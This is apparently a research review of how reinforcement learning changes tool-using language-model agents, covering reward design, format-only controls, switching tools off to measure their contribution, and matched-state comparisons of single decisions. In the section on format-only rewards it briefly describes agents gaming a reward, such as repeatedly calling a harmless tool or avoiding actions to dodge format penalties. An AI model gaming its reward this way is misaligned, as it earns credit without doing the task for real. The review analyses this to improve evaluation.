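*ToolRL* introduced the additive reward that later work builds on. The reward adds 1 for the right tags to a correctness score from −3 to 3, which gives partial credit for the tool's name, the argument names and the argument values. If the right call is `set_address(parcel_id=4471, address="12 Elm Road")`, the model can earn four points towards the correctness score, one for the tool, one for the set of argument names and one for each of the two values. The correctness score is then 6 × (points earned / 4) − 3.

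A call to `set_address` with the wrong parcel gets three of the four points, for a score of 1.5. A call to the wrong tool, `check_address`, with both arguments right also gets three points, so training rewards the two mistakes equally.

Two later papers try to fix this. *ToolRLA* multiplies the scores for tools and arguments, so a wrong tool reduces the whole product to zero. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.4 for the right tool, 0.3 for the right argument names and 0.3 for the right values, but it adds each score only if the previous level is correct. Choosing the wrong parcel would score 0.7, and choosing the wrong tool would score zero.

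Qian and colleagues trained small models on 4,000 single-step examples with GRPO, and compared their reward with a coarse one that gives correctness credit only for an exact match. The table shows overall scores on BFCL:

| Model | Untrained | Coarse reward | Partial credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4% | 36.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0% | 51.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% | 36.0% | 44.1% |

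Partial credit for names and values clearly helped two of the three models, but in different ways. The detailed scores suggest that Llama learned to write better arguments, since its accuracy on BFCL's single calls was 74.4% with partial credit and 52.0% with the coarse reward. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored almost the same on those calls with either reward, at 78.0% and 76.4%. Partial credit mostly preserved its ability to decline to call irrelevant tools, which it did correctly 56.4% of the time, compared with 12.2% under the coarse reward.

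*MATCH* trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same examples and tested it on BFCL and on API-Bank, a set of dialogues involving 73 tools. It also introduced a curriculum that picks training examples of suitable difficulty. The binary reward comes from *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* and is given only for a call that is both valid and correct.

| Reward | API-Bank, curriculum | API-Bank, all data | BFCL, curriculum | BFCL, all data |
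| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gated | 72.2% | 66.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |
| Additive, from *ToolRL* | 65.3% | 64.3% | 60.1% | 57.7% |
| Binary | 64.8% | 60.5% | 57.4% | 53.9% |

The gated reward scores highest in every column, but without the curriculum its lead over the additive reward on API-Bank shrinks from 6.9 to 2.4 points. Liu, Yin and colleagues also added the levels of the gate one at a time. Rewarding only the tool's name gave a score of 64.2% on API-Bank. Adding the argument names raised it to 69.5%, and adding the argument values raised it to 72.2%. That last step raised the score on the hardest of the benchmark's three difficulty levels from 45.8% to 62.6% and slightly lowered the scores on the other two.

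In *ToolRLA*, Qwen3-14B made errors in 15% of its tool calls and completed 88% of the tasks when trained with the multiplicative reward. With an additive reward, it made errors in 22% of its calls and completed 80% of the tasks, no better than with a plain success-or-failure reward (21% errors, 82% completed). I put less weight on these numbers because the benchmark is private and the error analysis is hard to reconstruct. The final agent completes 91% of 500 tasks, which leaves 45 failures, but the analysis covers 200 failures sorted by hand, so those must include repeated attempts or other queries.

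These experiments are decent evidence that a reward should distinguish a wrong tool from a wrong argument, but they don't show which skill produced the score. An ablation removes a training signal, but the model can still learn the skill from the remaining signals, since GRPO reinforces everything in a well-rewarded attempt. A richer reward can also help because fewer groups of attempts end with tied rewards, so the model learns more of every skill. The 5.3-point difference between "name only" and "name and argument names" therefore doesn't measure how much of the gain comes from argument names.

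These papers do not isolate the effect of the format reward. *MATCH* and *ToolRLA* keep the format term in every version of the reward, and *ToolRL* changes the term's weight but never trains on it alone. Giving format as much weight as correctness lowered the BFCL score of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 46.2% to 39.5%, again mostly because the model stopped declining irrelevant tools.

### Training a model on format alone

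The missing experiment would compare the RL model with a control that learns only the output format, starting from the same checkpoint and training on the same tasks. If the control scores nearly as high as the RL model, format explains most of the gain.

One version of the control uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but ordinary example calls contain the right tools and values, so the model also learns which ones to choose. A cleaner design would train only on syntax tokens, or on calls that are valid but irrelevant to the request.

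*ToolRL* has a rough approximation. Qian and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 400 examples to obtain what they call a "format-aware" starting point for a further RL run, and scored it before that run. These are the results on API-Bank, with the GRPO runs starting from the untrained model:

| Model | Untrained | SFT on 400 examples | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.7% | 53.6% | 63.2% |
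| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5% | 52.8% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.6% | 52.8% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 50.6% | 64.7% |

For the two weakest models, 400 examples were enough for about two-thirds of the gain from RL. That fits the idea that weak models mostly need to learn the format, though the examples taught more than format. For Qwen2.5-3B the short SFT did almost nothing, and for Qwen2.5-7B it did harm, so it can't serve as a control there. (The BFCL scores are less reliable for this comparison. The SFT rows for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models agree in six of seven columns, which looks like a copying error.)

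A larger study suggests that imitation can teach single calls at least as well as RL. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three sets of tool calls. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, SFT gave the best result in 15 of 18 settings. On one dataset, it raised Qwen3-4B from 76.6% to 88.0%, while GRPO reached 83.3%. When the test data came from a different dataset, GRPO won more often, but by less than a point on average.

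This contradicts *ToolRL*, where GRPO beat SFT by about 10 points. Part of the reason may be the quality of the SFT. Laskar and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and reached 88.0% with Qwen3-4B. Updating all the model's weights gave only 80.4%. Their SFT used complete, correct calls, so it doesn't isolate the effect of format either, but it does show that a gain on single calls needn't involve anything that only RL can teach.

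The other version of the control keeps RL but pays for valid form alone, whatever the tool or the values. The best examples come from mathematics, where "format" means presenting the final answer in a way that a program can extract:

- In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a model trained on format alone kept pace with one trained on correct answers for the first 15 steps. Format accounted for about 85% of the improvement in that phase. After that the format-only model barely improved, even after 100 steps.
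- *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that a format-only reward improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by about 29% on the MATH500 benchmark and 11% on average, still less than a reward for correct answers.
- *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found smaller effects. Across six models and five benchmarks, the format-only gains ranged from 0.1 to 11.5 points, with an average of 2.8.

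I expect tool-using agents to show the same early rise and plateau, perhaps with a larger rise because a tool call has more syntax to get wrong than a final answer. But there is little evidence for agents. *RODS* comes close to a format-only control, since the first of its three training stages rewards only well-formed calls that execute. Evaluating the model at the end of that stage, and again after extending the format-only training to the length of the full run, would provide that control.

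A format-only reward also distorts training, because the model learns the easiest way to earn it. An agent could, for example, call the same harmless tool every time. *FrameThinker* (2025), which trains a model to pick out frames from long videos, reports a similar problem even though correct answers were also rewarded. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model learned to avoid actions and guess, because every action risked a format error. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends giving the format reward only when the answer is also right. That is sensible for training a good agent, but the reward can then no longer serve as a control for the effect of format alone.

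Studies disagree about whether adding a format reward to an outcome reward helps. *MEM1* (2025) trained an agent to answer questions that combine two searches. With a penalty for wrong tags, the agent learned faster but ended at 46.6% exact matches, against 70.9% with the outcome reward alone. A wrong tag ended the turn and lost the agent a full point, which may have discouraged exploration. *SSRL* (2025), which trains a model to search its own knowledge, found that a format reward helped on every benchmark. Both results measure the effect of adding a format reward, which is weak evidence of how much of the outcome-trained model's score came from format.

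*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), which describes a 35-billion-parameter agent, shows why a control is needed. Its developers argue that tool-use failures are "not only local formatting errors" and that RL is therefore necessary. They first used SFT to teach correctly formatted calls, then ran RL on 64 hard tasks, and they report only one score for both stages together. On τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the average rose from 32.5% to 82.5%. But 32.5% is their own measurement of the starting model, whose official score is 81.2%, so the gain is 50 points by their baseline and about one by the official score. Part of the gap between the baselines could come from the developers' use of a different model to play the customer, or from a harness that rejects many of the starting model's calls. Rerunning the starting model with repaired calls would show how much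 of the 50-point gain came from better formatting.

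## Switching the tool off to see what it contributes

Repairing a model's tool calls shows how much of a gain depends on their form, but not whether the calls helped. After RL, an agent may score higher because it uses its tool better or because it has become better at the task itself. Researchers can separate these two causes by testing each checkpoint with and without the tool.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, switched the tool off for models that answer questions about images. The only tool crops and enlarges part of an image, which helps when the answer depends on a small detail such as a distant sign. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model that had never trained with such a tool, and Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter model that had. Both received 1,600 GRPO updates on about 15,000 questions, with an outcome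 reward for the right answer and no bonus for using the tool. Every 80 updates, they tested both models on six benchmarks of fine visual detail.

### Gain and harm

Let *W*(*t*) be a checkpoint's accuracy with the tool after *t* updates, *N*(*t*) its accuracy with no tool, and *G*(*t*) = *W*(*t*) − *N*(*t*) the difference the tool makes. The improvement with the tool then splits into two parts:

*W*(*t*) − *W*(0) = [*N*(*t*) − *N*(0)] + [*G*(*t*) − *G*(0)]

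The first bracket is the "intrinsic" improvement, which appears even without the tool. The second is the change in the tool's effect.

A tool that makes no difference on average may do nothing, or it may correct as many answers as it spoils. Ma and colleagues therefore sort the questions by whether the same checkpoint gets them right without the tool. Its score with the tool is its tool-free score, plus the failures it now corrects, minus the successes it now spoils. Either can happen with or without a call:

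*G* = call gain + no-call gain − call harm − no-call harm

Each term is a product of three factors. For the two call terms, they are:

- call gain = P(failure) × P(call | failure) × P(right | call, failure)
- call harm = P(success) × P(call | success) × P(wrong | call, success)

"Failure" and "success" refer to the model's result on the test without the tool, and the vertical bar means "given". The factors are how many such cases there are, how often the model calls the tool on them, and the results of those calls. The no-call terms replace "call" with "no call". An answer can change even when the model doesn't call the tool, because the prompt now includes a description of it.

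Here is an invented test with 100 questions:

| | Before RL | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right without the tool | 50 | 65 |
| Failures corrected after a call | +5 | +5 |
| Failures corrected without a call | +2 | +1 |
| Successes spoiled after a call | −8 | −2 |
| Successes spoiled without a call | −3 | −1 |
| Right with the tool | 46 | 68 |

Training raises the score with the tool by 22 points. Of these, 15 come from the model's improvement without the tool, and the other 7 come from the change in the tool's effect, from −4 to +3. The tool's effect improves because its harm falls by 8 points while its gain falls by only 1, so training made the tool less harmful rather than more useful.

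Call gain stayed at 5 points because, after training, the model called the tool on a larger share of its failures but had fewer failures left, and its calls were no more likely to correct them. Before training, it called the tool on 20 of its 50 failures and corrected 5, so the product of the factors was 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.05. Afterwards, it called the tool on 20 of 35 failures and again corrected 5, so the product was 0.35 × 0.57 × 0.25 = 0.05.

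### What training changed

The real results look much like this. The table shows averages over the six benchmarks:

| | Qwen2.5-VL before | Qwen2.5-VL after | Qwen3-VL before | Qwen3-VL after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 69.3% |
| Accuracy with the tool | 41.9% | 65.4% | 61.2% | 74.2% |
| Calls on failures that corrected them | 9.7% | 13.2% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
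| Calls on successes that spoiled them | 39.8% | 4.4% | 15.7% | 6.8% |

Training raised Qwen2.5-VL's score by 23.4 points with the tool and 15.0 points without it. Most of the 8.4-point difference made up for an initial deficit, because the untrained model scored 6.4 points lower with the tool than without it. Qwen3-VL improved by 13.0 points with the tool and 16.3 without it, so the tool's contribution to its score fell by 3.3 points during training.

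Ma and colleagues attribute 30% of the change in Qwen2.5-VL and 22% of the change in Qwen3-VL to the tool. These figures add up the size of the changes over all of training, regardless of direction. For Qwen3-VL, the 22% reflects a decline in the tool's advantage.

The evidence that the tool does less harm after training is much clearer than any evidence that it helps more. For Qwen2.5-VL, the 95% interval for the share of successes that the tool spoiled fell from 30–52% before training to 3–6% after. The intervals for the share of failures that it corrected overlap (3–17% before and 10–17% after).

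However, the remaining failures are harder than the original ones, so a flat correction rate could hide better tool use. The correction rate rose substantially on the questions each model failed at the start, but barely moved on those it still couldn't answer without the tool. Neither result is conclusive, because the original failures include many questions that the trained model can now answer without the tool, and the persistent failures are the hardest by construction.

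Ma and colleagues also examined 370 persistent failures of Qwen2.5-VL that the tool didn't fix either. The trained model didn't call the tool in 271 of them, and called it without success in the other 99. Two of the researchers labelled all 99, along with a random sample of 100 from the 271. They judged that the model should have called the tool in 82 of the 100 sampled cases, which would mean about 220 missed calls across the 271. In the 99 cases where it did call the tool, the model cropped the wrong region 52 times and misread a good crop 37 times. In the other 10, the detail was still too hard to make out.

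These are mostly poor decisions rather than malformed calls, but calling the tool more often wouldn't fix many of them. The model's other calls on failures work about 13% of the time, and at that rate the missed calls would correct around 30 of the 220. In a separate run, Ma and colleagues added a small bonus for correct answers that used the tool. Qwen2.5-VL then called the tool more often and corrected more failures, but it also turned more successes into failures.

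### Interference from tool descriptions

A tool's description can lower a model's accuracy even if the model never uses the tool. When Ma and colleagues showed the untrained Qwen2.5-VL the description but forbade calls, its accuracy fell from 48.4% to 42.6%. Accuracy with the working tool was only slightly lower, so the description could account for most of the accuracy the model initially lost when given the tool. RL then reduced the harm from the description.

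Qwen3-VL dropped further, from 53.0% with no tool description to 40.0% with a description and a ban on using the tool, but probably for a different reason. Its no-call harm was only about 1 point when it was free to call the tool. It had learned to zoom, and the ban probably hurt because it prevented the model from answering the way it usually did. The tool's measured contribution therefore depends heavily on the baseline, at 8 points compared with no description and 21 compared with a description and a ban.

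Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, found an even larger effect with a calculator. They gave Qwen3-4B school mathematics problems with distracting details added:

| Condition | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary reasoning | 85.4% |
| Tool-calling prompt format, no tool | 84.8% |
| Dummy calculator that computes nothing | 30.6% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% |

The calculator seems to add 21 points compared with the dummy, yet the model scored 33 points higher with no tool. The format alone barely lowered this model's score, but it lowered Qwen3-32B's by 12.8 points. The loss with the dummy reflects both making calls and getting useless results. A starting checkpoint with this kind of handicap could gain a lot from RL without getting better at mathematics.

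The effect of removing tools also depends on the harness. *AlphaDiana* (2026) removed the tools and their descriptions from two harnesses and tested each with two models on two benchmarks. Average accuracy fell in three of four comparisons with one harness and rose in three of four with the other.

### Checking the tool-free baseline

A model trained with a tool may come to depend on it, and switching the tool off would then understate the model's own ability. To check this, Ma and colleagues repeated the training without the tool. When tested with the tool off, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% if trained without it and 63.6% if trained with it, while Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%. The small differences support using tool-off accuracy as the baseline. Qwen2.5-VL also came within about a point of its best result without the tool in training or testing.

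Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, argue that a tool can help during training even if the model later stops using it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on questions about the three-dimensional layout of scenes. The agent used its zoom tool in about 20% of attempts early on and about 2% by the end, while its accuracy rose to 59.2%. The same training without the tool reached 58.1%. Practice with the tool may therefore explain some of the improvement in the model's ability to answer without it, but the 1.1-point difference is small enough to be training noise.

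Intrinsic improvement may come from learning the answer format rather than from better perception or reasoning. In training, only answers inside a set marker could earn the reward. If the tests also required the marker, learning to use it would raise scores both with and without the tool.

Randomness also inflates both gain and harm. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the same database agent repeatedly and found that about 20% of tasks changed outcome between any two runs. With that much variation, a tool that does nothing would appear to correct 10% of tasks and spoil another 10%. The difference between gain and harm would still be right on average. But if a model only became more consistent, gain and harm would both fall, and Ma and colleagues saw both fall late in training. They tested at temperature 0, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove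 it. Running the tool-free test twice would show how much of the gain and harm is noise.

### Which benchmarks allow the method

The method needs tasks that a model can sometimes solve without the tool, as is the case for many visual questions. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two trained agents that write code to process images. Of the problems that the agent DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93% were also solved by at least one of two tool-free models. For the agent Thyme, the figure was 96%. On problems where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, turning tools on changed 9.3% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.4% from right to wrong.

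Tools can also lead larger models to wrong answers. *ReVision* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3.5-397B search and code tools for 11,572 visual questions. The model's average accuracy rose from 57.8% to 60.1%, but its answers to 9.7% of the questions went from right to wrong, some of them presumably by chance.

This overlap limits what the crop-and-zoom study can show about other agents. If a model can learn to answer most questions without zooming, better zooming adds little reward during RL. Some tasks can't be done without the tool. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3 models of 4 and 30 billion parameters got at most 0.4% of answers right on a long reasoning task once they could no longer run code.

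Models can answer many questions in some search benchmarks without searching, and almost none in others. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model answered 44.5% of BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, within four attempts and without search. On new questions about events from the previous 90 days, every model scored below 2% without search. Search can therefore turn very few correct answers into wrong ones on the new questions, and nearly the whole score with search counts as gain. Comparing results with and without search can't show whether RL improved the agent's queries, its reading of the results or its choice of sources.

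For agents that have to change something, the tool-free score can be meaningless. Without `set_address`, the parcel agent scores zero before and after training, so under this method its entire improvement counts as the tool's contribution. The score can also be misleadingly high. In τ-bench, a customer service simulation like τ²-Bench, success depends on the final state of a database. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, because some requests require no change.

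| Benchmark | What researchers can switch off | What this can measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The six crop-and-zoom benchmarks | The zoom tool | Intrinsic improvement, gain and harm |
| BrowseComp | Search | The same, with remembered facts counted as intrinsic |
| LiveBrowseComp | Search | Almost only gain |
| DeepCoder-MT | Test results between submissions | The value of feedback |
| WebArena | Extra tools such as APIs, but not the browser | The value of the extra tools |
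| BFCL, ALFWorld, WebShop, AppWorld, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, τ-bench | Nothing, because the actions are the task | – |

When a task is impossible without a tool, researchers may still be able to replace the tool. The agent that Khoeurn and colleagues studied has a tool that translates structured requests into database queries. The translations also reveal the names of tables and columns, which the agent can't look up elsewhere. On 197 tasks, removing the tool lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 64.8% to 58.2%, which was not statistically significant. Replacing it with a lookup that only reveals the names raised the score to 83.1%. Access to the names therefore added 24.9 points, and using the translator instead of the lookup lowered the score by 18.3 points, partly because the translator often failed. Qwen3.5-27B's score fell much further without the tool, from 45.0% to 9.6%,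 but it too scored higher with the lookup (57.9%) than with the translator.

Khoeurn and colleagues' design could be used to compare checkpoints from before and after RL, although they did not do this. In the parcel task, researchers could replace `find_parcel` with a list of the customer's parcels in the prompt and leave `set_address` in place. If the gain from RL disappeared, it would have come from finding the parcels, while any gain that remained would have come from what the agent does once it has that information.

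## Comparing single decisions from the same situation

When an agent's task is to change something, researchers can't disable its actions to see what they contribute. They can still ask whether the model chooses better actions after training than before. Comparing success rates doesn't show this, because the two versions of the model don't face the same choices. For example, a parcel agent that looks up the book on its first turn has the wrong record on its second, so its next choice is harder than that of an agent that looked up the lamp.

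Scoring the actions in each model's own trajectories still mixes how well the model chooses with how hard its situations are. Suppose both models choose well in 90% of easy situations and 50% of hard ones. If one model spends 80% of its turns in easy situations and the other 40%, their shares of good choices are 82% and 66%, although they would choose equally well in the same situation.

Saved trajectories can put both models in the same situation, but only for one action at a time. *The Replay Gap* (2026) swapped one model for another early in an attempt, and 74–77% of the continuations departed from the original at the first action. When the same model continued, 6% or 35% did, depending on the setup. Scoring the new model against the rest of the old recording would have meant judging 92–97% of its later decisions in states that never occurred. A fair comparison starts both models from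 the same point and scores only the next action each one chooses.

### The matched-state method

Zhu and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO. It works like this:

1. Both models attempt tasks, and the researchers save states from the middle of the attempts. A state includes the current observation and the history that led to it. Half of the states come from each model, so the pool doesn't favor either one's usual situations.
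2. At every state, each model independently produces 16 possible next actions. One action would be a poor sample, because a model often chooses differently when asked again.
3. A scoring rule rates each action, and the researchers average the 16 scores for each model.

The hard part is the scoring rule. Zhu and colleagues used two tasks with reliable scores for single steps.

On FrozenLake, a program can calculate the exact value of every move by working backwards from the end of the turn budget. With *n* turns left, the value of action *a* in state *s* is

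*Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*) = *r* + 0.95 × max *Q*ₙ₋₁(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. The value is zero when no turns are left or the game has ended. The factor 0.95 makes a later success worth less than an earlier one. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and the agent is four moves away, a step along the shortest path is worth 0.95³, or 0.86. A step in the opposite direction is worth 0.95⁵, or 0.77, and a step into a hole is worth 0.

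On DeepCoder-MT, each action is a complete program, and its score is the share of the official unit tests it passes. This rule ignores later turns, whereas the FrozenLake rule assumes the agent plays them perfectly.

Zhu and colleagues applied both rules to ordinary states from the middle of attempts and to "error states", where they had inserted a mistake as the previous action. They also let both models continue from the error states to the end of the task.

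| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary states where the trained model chose better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Error states where the trained model chose better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success from error states, untrained model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success from error states, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

RL raised this model's success rate on both tasks when it had enough turns, but its ordinary decisions became slightly worse on average. Its advantage over the model before RL appeared after errors. These step-level results come from one 4-billion-parameter model. Zhu and colleagues tested the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and two other model families, but not their single decisions.

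### Did ordinary decisions get worse?

"No improvement" is a safer reading than "decline". If the pool held 500 independent states, a share of 46.8% would be within the range expected by chance for two equally good models, but 42.8% would be outside it.

Ties add to the uncertainty. FrozenLake has only four moves, so both models may choose the same one all 16 times, and on DeepCoder-MT both may write programs that pass every test or none. Zhu and colleagues don't say how they count ties. If 20% of the FrozenLake states were ties and were counted as "not better" for the trained model, the untrained model would have been better on only 37.2% of states, a smaller share than the trained model.

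*PivotOPD* (2026) compares a model trained by a standard distillation method with the untrained model on 72 mistakes, and counts ties separately. The trained model recovered more often from 20 of the mistakes, less often from 4, and equally often from 48. The split of 20 to 4 is a clear improvement (*p* ≈ 0.002), but it would look like a failure if reported only as "better on 28%".

The average scores also show no improvement on ordinary states, and they don't depend on how anyone counts ties. The error-state result is even more reliable, because unless ties count as wins for the trained model, the untrained model can't have been better on more than about a third of those states.

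More seriously, the scores may undervalue actions that gather information. In the parcel task, `check_address` changes nothing, so a rule that measured only visible progress would give it no credit. On DeepCoder-MT, a rough program that reveals which tests fail can be a sensible use of one turn out of ten, but it gets a low score. GRPO rewarded only the final result, so the model had no reason to make its early drafts as good as possible. Some of the apparent decline could come from a strategy of submitting early and revising.

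This objection is weaker on FrozenLake, where the score does account for later turns. But the score assumes perfect play, which may be the wrong assumption for an imperfect agent. A short path beside a row of holes has the highest exact value, but an agent that sometimes missteps may do better on a longer, safer path.

The alternative is to score an action by what the agent itself achieves afterwards. *AgentPRM* (2025) defines an action's value as the agent's expected success if it takes that action and then continues with its own choices. An action that gathers useful information therefore scores higher if it leads to more successes. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, estimated such values on WebShop by running 40 continuations from each product the agent could click.

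However, the estimates require many runs and are noisy. Sampling 16 actions from each of two models and running 40 continuations per action would take 1,280 runs for one state, and each action's estimate could still have a standard error of up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers would also have to decide which model continues after each action, since an exploratory action may be valuable only if that model can use its result.

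### What happens after an error

Zhu and colleagues created the error states artificially. For FrozenLake, they took a random state, made a random move, and kept the result if it was farther from the goal. For DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, alter the program, and kept the result if it passed fewer tests. They describe both as proxies for real errors.

Part of the "recovery" measured by the FrozenLake proxy may be a habit of backtracking. Moves on this grid are deterministic, so after a step that lengthens the path, stepping straight back is always one of the best moves. A model that had only learned to reverse its last move would score perfectly on the error states and usually badly on the ordinary ones, which resembles the pattern in the table. Backtracking can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that only stepped back and forth would never reach the goal, and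 the trained model reached it more often.

Real errors are often harder to undo than random damage that a small model has done to a decent program, which is probably easier to spot. A fault in a program the model wrote itself may reflect a misunderstanding that persists when the model tries to fix it.

Success rates from error states rose by 12.7 and 15.6 points, which shows that the better next actions helped complete tasks. The gain may not be specific to errors, since the trained model also succeeds more often from the start of a task. Running the same continuations from ordinary states would show whether its advantage is larger after an error.

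For the BFCL test, Zhu and colleagues collected 191 partial trajectories containing real tool-call errors, 91 from the trained model and 100 from the untrained one, and gave each model one further action in each. The trained model corrected 41.4% of the errors (79) and the untrained one 27.2% (52). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.003, even in an unpaired test). In one example, the trained model removed an argument that the tool didn't support, while the untrained model repeated the call. Such a correction is both a step towards error recovery and an improvement in format compliance.

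A model can correct a call and still fail the task. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, measures correction and completion separately. On its BFCL tasks, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 43% of errors and completed 19% of recoveries, while the open model Gemma-4-31B corrected 30% but completed 24%. The rise from 27.2% to 41.4% is therefore weak evidence of how many more BFCL tasks the trained model would complete.

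In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern. They trained Qwen3-8B with Reinforce++, another RL method, and used a stronger model to find the errors in the agent's attempts on BFCL and τ²-Bench. Before training, 83.7% of attempts contained an error, and the agent later corrected 18.7% of the faulty steps. Training reduced the number of errors but left the recovery rate largely unchanged.

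Both studies may be right. Li and Cai didn't match the states, so the errors left after training may have been harder to fix, as with the crop-and-zoom models. Their RL run also raised the average score by only 1.7 points, which leaves little gain to explain. Still, their result is a good reason not to assume that RL always improves recovery and leaves decisions the same.

*Bench2Robust* (2026) offers some support for Zhu and colleagues. RL raised the pass rate by 6 to 7 points on tasks with inserted faults. On undisturbed tasks, the trained model with recovery hints in its prompt scored within half a point of the untrained model. This shows that the two abilities can change separately, but the training specifically targeted recovery, so ordinary RL may not have the same effect.

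### Later turns and earlier checkpoints

Zhu and colleagues also grouped the states by how much of the turn budget the agent had used. Early in an attempt, the trained model had little or no advantage and sometimes chose worse. Its relative performance improved as the attempt went on, and it eventually chose better.

They interpret this as resilience over long tasks, but it may be another instance of the error-state result. An attempt still running late in its budget has not yet succeeded, so its history is more likely to contain mistakes. Late states also come disproportionately from hard tasks. *The Handoff Tax* (2026), a study in which one model takes over another's attempt, avoids this bias by choosing switch points separately for each difficulty level. Comparing late states with and without earlier errors would show whether the turn number itself matters.

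To see when the pattern arose, Zhu and colleagues tested checkpoints from throughout training on a fixed pool of 512 states per task, with eight actions at each state. On DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.331 while the average step score fell by 0.097. On FrozenLake, the trajectory reward also rose and the step score tended to fall. The pattern therefore developed gradually during training rather than appearing only at the last checkpoint.

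The size of the fall is less certain because all 512 states came from the untrained model's attempts. As training went on, the current model was less and less likely to produce those histories. The matched pool in the main experiment is fairer because half of its states come from each model.

An outcome reward could also cause a real decline. Among successful attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, *ProAS* (2026) classified 41.6% of the steps on ALFWorld and 39.6% on WebShop as unreasonable. Training reinforced those steps too. A careless step lowers the agent's reward only a little when later turns can repair the damage.

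### How small changes add up

Small gains in reliability at each step compound for decisions as they do for formatting. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.90 and any mistake makes the task fail, it completes 30 steps with probability 0.90³⁰, or about 0.04. At 0.97 per step, the probability is about 0.40.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the longest task that an agent completes with probability *s*, given a success probability *p* per step:

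*H* ≈ ln *s* / ln *p*

With this formula, an agent has an even chance of completing about 7 steps when *p* is 0.90 and about 23 when *p* is 0.97. The formula assumes that *p* stays constant, that steps are independent, and that the agent never corrects itself.

If we drop the last assumption, better recovery can produce the same gain without better ordinary decisions. Suppose the agent makes a mistake on 10% of its steps both before and after training, but learns to repair 70% of its mistakes. Only 3% of its steps then leave an unrepaired mistake, so its chance of completing 30 steps rises from 0.04 to 0.40. It could even make mistakes on 12% of its steps and do just as well by repairing three-quarters of them. But repairs use up turns, which fits the trained model losing its advantage on DeepCoder-MT when it had only a quarter of the usual budget.

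Sinha and colleagues also suggest why models might differ after an error. They had models keep a running total over many turns, and they inserted wrong answers into the history. Models that answered without reasoning then made more mistakes of their own. Qwen3 models that used the reasoning they had learned through RL were as accurate at turn 100 with a history full of errors as with a correct one. One possible reason is that RL makes a model less likely to continue patterns in its context. Another is that the harness deleted earlier reasoning from the prompt, which may have reduced the influence of past turns.

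Step scores on a fixed set of states are therefore a loose guide to success. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, prove a bound for agents that operate graphical interfaces:

success rate ≥ 1 − *H* × *C* × (1 − *M* − *η*)

In this formula, *H* is the maximum number of steps. *M* is how often the agent chooses the recorded action on the fixed states, and *η* is how often it chooses a different action that is also valid. *C* is the largest factor by which the agent visits any state more often than the fixed set contains it. With 10 steps, 97% valid choices and *C* = 1, the agent succeeds at least 70% of the time. At *C* = 2 the guaranteed success rate drops to 40%, and at *C* = 4 there is no guarantee. RL can raise *C* because it changes which states an agent visits.

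*OpenCUA* (2025) reports a closer relationship. Across computer-use models, single-step accuracy clearly tracked success on live tasks limited to 15 steps. Its developers expect this under a low limit because agents have few steps in which to recover from earlier mistakes. A correlation across models also may not hold for one model before and after RL.

### Likely actions, unlikely trajectories

Zhu and colleagues looked for a similar contrast between steps and whole attempts in the models' probabilities. On Terminal-Bench, they measured how likely the untrained model was to write recorded actions from both models, using negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less likely text. It averaged 10.25 for the untrained model's own actions and 12.20 for the trained model's, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. If these are totals per action, as the paper's formula implies, the untrained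 model was about seven times less likely to write a typical action from the trained model than one of its own. That is a modest difference for commands many tokens long.

For whole trajectories, they added up a log ratio over the turns:

LLR = Σ [log *π*_RL(*r*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ) − log *π*_B(*r*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ)]

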